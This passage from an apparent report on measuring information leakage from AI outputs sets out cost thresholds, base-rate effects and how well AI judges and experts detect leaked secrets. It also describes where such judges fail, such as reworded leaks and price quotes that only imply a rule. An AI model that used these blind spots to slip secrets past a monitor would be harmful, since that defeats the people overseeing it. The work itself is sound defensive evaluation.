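*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that companies might count models they only expect their competitors to build. Each could then behave recklessly partly because it predicts that the others will. A sensible compromise is to use a fixed baseline to decide whether a model needs safeguards. Competitors' models would matter only in deciding whether a particular safeguard still achieves anything, and only after testers had given both models the same tasks.

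### The cost of each mistake

With a baseline in place, an evaluator still has to decide how likely a leak must be before it justifies blocking an output. Let p be the probability that the output is a leak, M the cost of missing a leak, and H the cost of blocking a harmless answer. Letting the output through costs p × M on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p) × H. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

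p > H ÷ (H + M)

If a leaked pricing rule costs the manufacturer $300 and a wrongly blocked answer costs it $20 in lost business, the manufacturer should block any output with more than a 6.25% chance of being a leak. If missing a leak were 10,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless answer, as it might be for a dangerous pathogen, the threshold would be 0.01%.

Estimating p takes more than the judge's accuracy, because it also depends on how common leaks are. Take a judge that detects 68% of leaks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, like the best AI judge in the code experiment. There, 1.97% of the functions behaved like the originals, so suppose that the same share of outputs leak. The share of flags that are right is

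(leak rate × detection rate) ÷ (leak rate × detection rate + harmless rate × false positive rate)

The table applies this to 10,000 outputs, and then repeats the calculation for a much lower leak rate.

| | 1.97% of outputs leak | 0.1% of outputs leak |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks | 197 | 10 |
| Leaks caught | 134 | 7 |
| Leaks missed | 63 | 3 |
| False alarms | 98 | 100 |
| Share of flags that are right | 58% | 6% |

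The judge is equally accurate in both columns. When leaks are rare, there are many more harmless outputs for it to flag by mistake, so false alarms far outnumber the leaks it catches. At the lower leak rate, a flagged answer has a 6.4% chance of being a leak, barely enough for the manufacturer to gain anything by blocking it.

For the pathogen, about 0.03% of the outputs that pass the judge are still leaks, which is above the 0.01% threshold. Under the formula, the developer should therefore block every output, including those the judge approved. In practice, the developer would need a better judge or have to limit who can ask about the subject.

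Reducing false alarms usually helps more than catching a few extra leaks. This judge plausibly detects between 58% and 78% of leaks. At the higher leak rate, moving from the bottom of that range to the top raises the share of flags that are correct only from 54% to 61%, while doubling the false positive rate to 2% lowers it to 41%. If 0.1% of outputs leak, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.07% for half the flags to be correct.

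A second, more careful test can remove most of the false alarms. Running each function takes about two minutes, so running the 232 that the judge flagged one at a time would take about eight hours, compared with two weeks for all 10,000. The evaluator can estimate how many leaks the judge missed by also running a random sample of the functions that passed. A sample of 500 would contain about three missed leaks.

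The second test needs a threshold too. Meeus and colleagues used agreement on 80% of inputs, though they acknowledge that there is probably "no single correct choice". It would be safer to set the threshold according to what the remaining 20% contains, since a wrong discount threshold matters far more to a rival than a missing error message.

### People, AI models, decoders and direct execution

When the secret is a program or a formula, the most reliable way to compare the original and the copy is to run both. This doesn't work for a diagnosis or a negotiating position, and it covers only the inputs someone thought to try. A trained decoder can find signals that no reader would notice, but somebody has to train it for a particular model and kind of secret, and it may raise many false alarms.

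Human experts can judge almost any text and explain why a detail matters, but they are slow and don't always agree. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts judged whether models' answers showed signs of memorization. Agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.88 (kappa). An AI judge's kappa with the experts' combined verdict was 0.77, so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another.

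Several other recent studies compare AI judges with people on whether two answers have the same meaning. *SciEGQA* (2025) had several AI judges vote on answers about scientific documents, and the majority agreed with people on 184 of 200. *CIPHER* (2026) tested whether models could draw inferences from privacy-protected records. Two researchers reviewed 750 of an AI judge's decisions on the answers, with a kappa of 0.91. They recorded whether they agreed with the judge's existing decisions, which may have biased them toward agreeing.

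Judges do less well when they have to give a grade. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), a judge scored how similar five answers were in meaning. Its score matched the experts' exactly 66% of the time and was within one point 91% of the time. A one-point error has little effect on an average, but it can reverse the verdict on an output whose score is next to the cut-off.

A single agreement figure can also hide which kind of mistake a judge makes. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports 88.3% agreement between an AI judge and people on answers to legal questions:

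| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted, often because they were true but not specific enough, and accepted 3.2% of those that people rejected. If "correct" meant that an output conveyed the secret, the judge would miss 15% of leaks and wrongly flag 3.2% of harmless outputs. At a leak rate of 1.97%, only about 35% of the outputs it flagged would be leaks, despite its high agreement with people.

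Small judge models may be especially likely to miss reworded leaks. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) found that a small judge and a much larger one differed in accuracy by only 1.4% on average, but the small judge was usually stricter and marked less obvious rewordings as wrong.

### Validating a judge for a new domain

A judge that does well on legal or scientific questions may still fail to recognise a leaked price list. Before relying on a judge, an evaluator should write down which facts make the source valuable and collect test outputs that include difficult cases. For the pricing memo, the difficult cases would include the true rule in new words, a near-copy with one wrong number, a list of prices that implies the rule, and public statements about discounts.

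At least two people who know the business should label these outputs separately, without seeing the judge's verdicts. If they often disagree with each other, the question is unclear, and they need a better definition of a leak before they can blame the judge. The evaluator can also check whether the experts read carefully or just approve what they are given, by planting a few wrong labels for them to review. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a similar test, in which researchers falsified three of the twelve probability estimates they sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons for them.

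The evaluator should choose the judge's instructions and cut-off using one part of the test set, then measure the judge's accuracy on the rest. Otherwise the result will be too favourable, since a judge's accuracy can depend heavily on its prompt, as it did in the code experiment. The order of the texts can also matter. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) has a judge compare two answers twice, in opposite orders, and averages the scores.

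The evaluator should report detection and false positive rates separately for each subject, as *CIPHER* does with its agreement scores in three domains. Measuring a low false positive rate takes many harmless examples. If a judge raises no false alarms on 300 harmless outputs, its false positive rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of examples, so confirming a rate as low as 0.07% would take more than 4,000. The evaluator should repeat these measurements whenever the judge's model or instructions change.

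### The verdict on outputs A to D

We need some assumptions to assess the four outputs fully. The manufacturer quotes prices only to customers who have promised confidentiality, so its rule is secret. The manufacturer has also run the AI system many times with and without the memo. Outputs A, B and C appeared only when the system had the memo, and output D appeared either way.

The two recipients are the buyer and a rival. The buyer needs at least 380 units, believes what she reads, and would otherwise rely on her own knowledge. The rival could learn the rule through lawful market research, paying $500 for the two discount rates and $1,500 for the order size at which the rate changes. If it had output C, it would instead spend $50 of staff time working the rule out from the prices.

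| Output | Provenance | Overlap (ROUGE-L F1) | Buyer's gain | Rival's saved cost | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: copy with the wrong threshold | Memo | 0.94 | $0 | $500 | Partial leak |
| B: true rule in new words | Memo | 0 | $292 | $2,000 | Full leak |
| C: four price quotes | Memo | 0.13 | $292 | $1,950 | Full leak |
| D: "Large orders earn discounts." | Memo not needed | 0.10 | $0 | $0 | No leak |

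Output A is the hardest to classify. It is useless to the buyer, but a rival that doesn't trust the wrong threshold would only need to research that figure. A company would let output A pass if it ignored leaks worth less than $1,000, but would block it if its limit were $250.

A different baseline would change the verdict on B and C. If customers had posted their invoices on an open forum, the rival could have learned the rule for almost nothing, and neither output would have saved it much. Both outputs would still have come from the memo, so the manufacturer would have reason to fix its AI system.

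The choice of judge matters most for output C. Its overlap score is almost the same as D's, which reveals nothing. A judge that looked for the three secret facts one at a time might also pass C, because C never mentions a discount rate or a threshold. To catch it, the judge has to calculate the unit price in each quote and compare the results.
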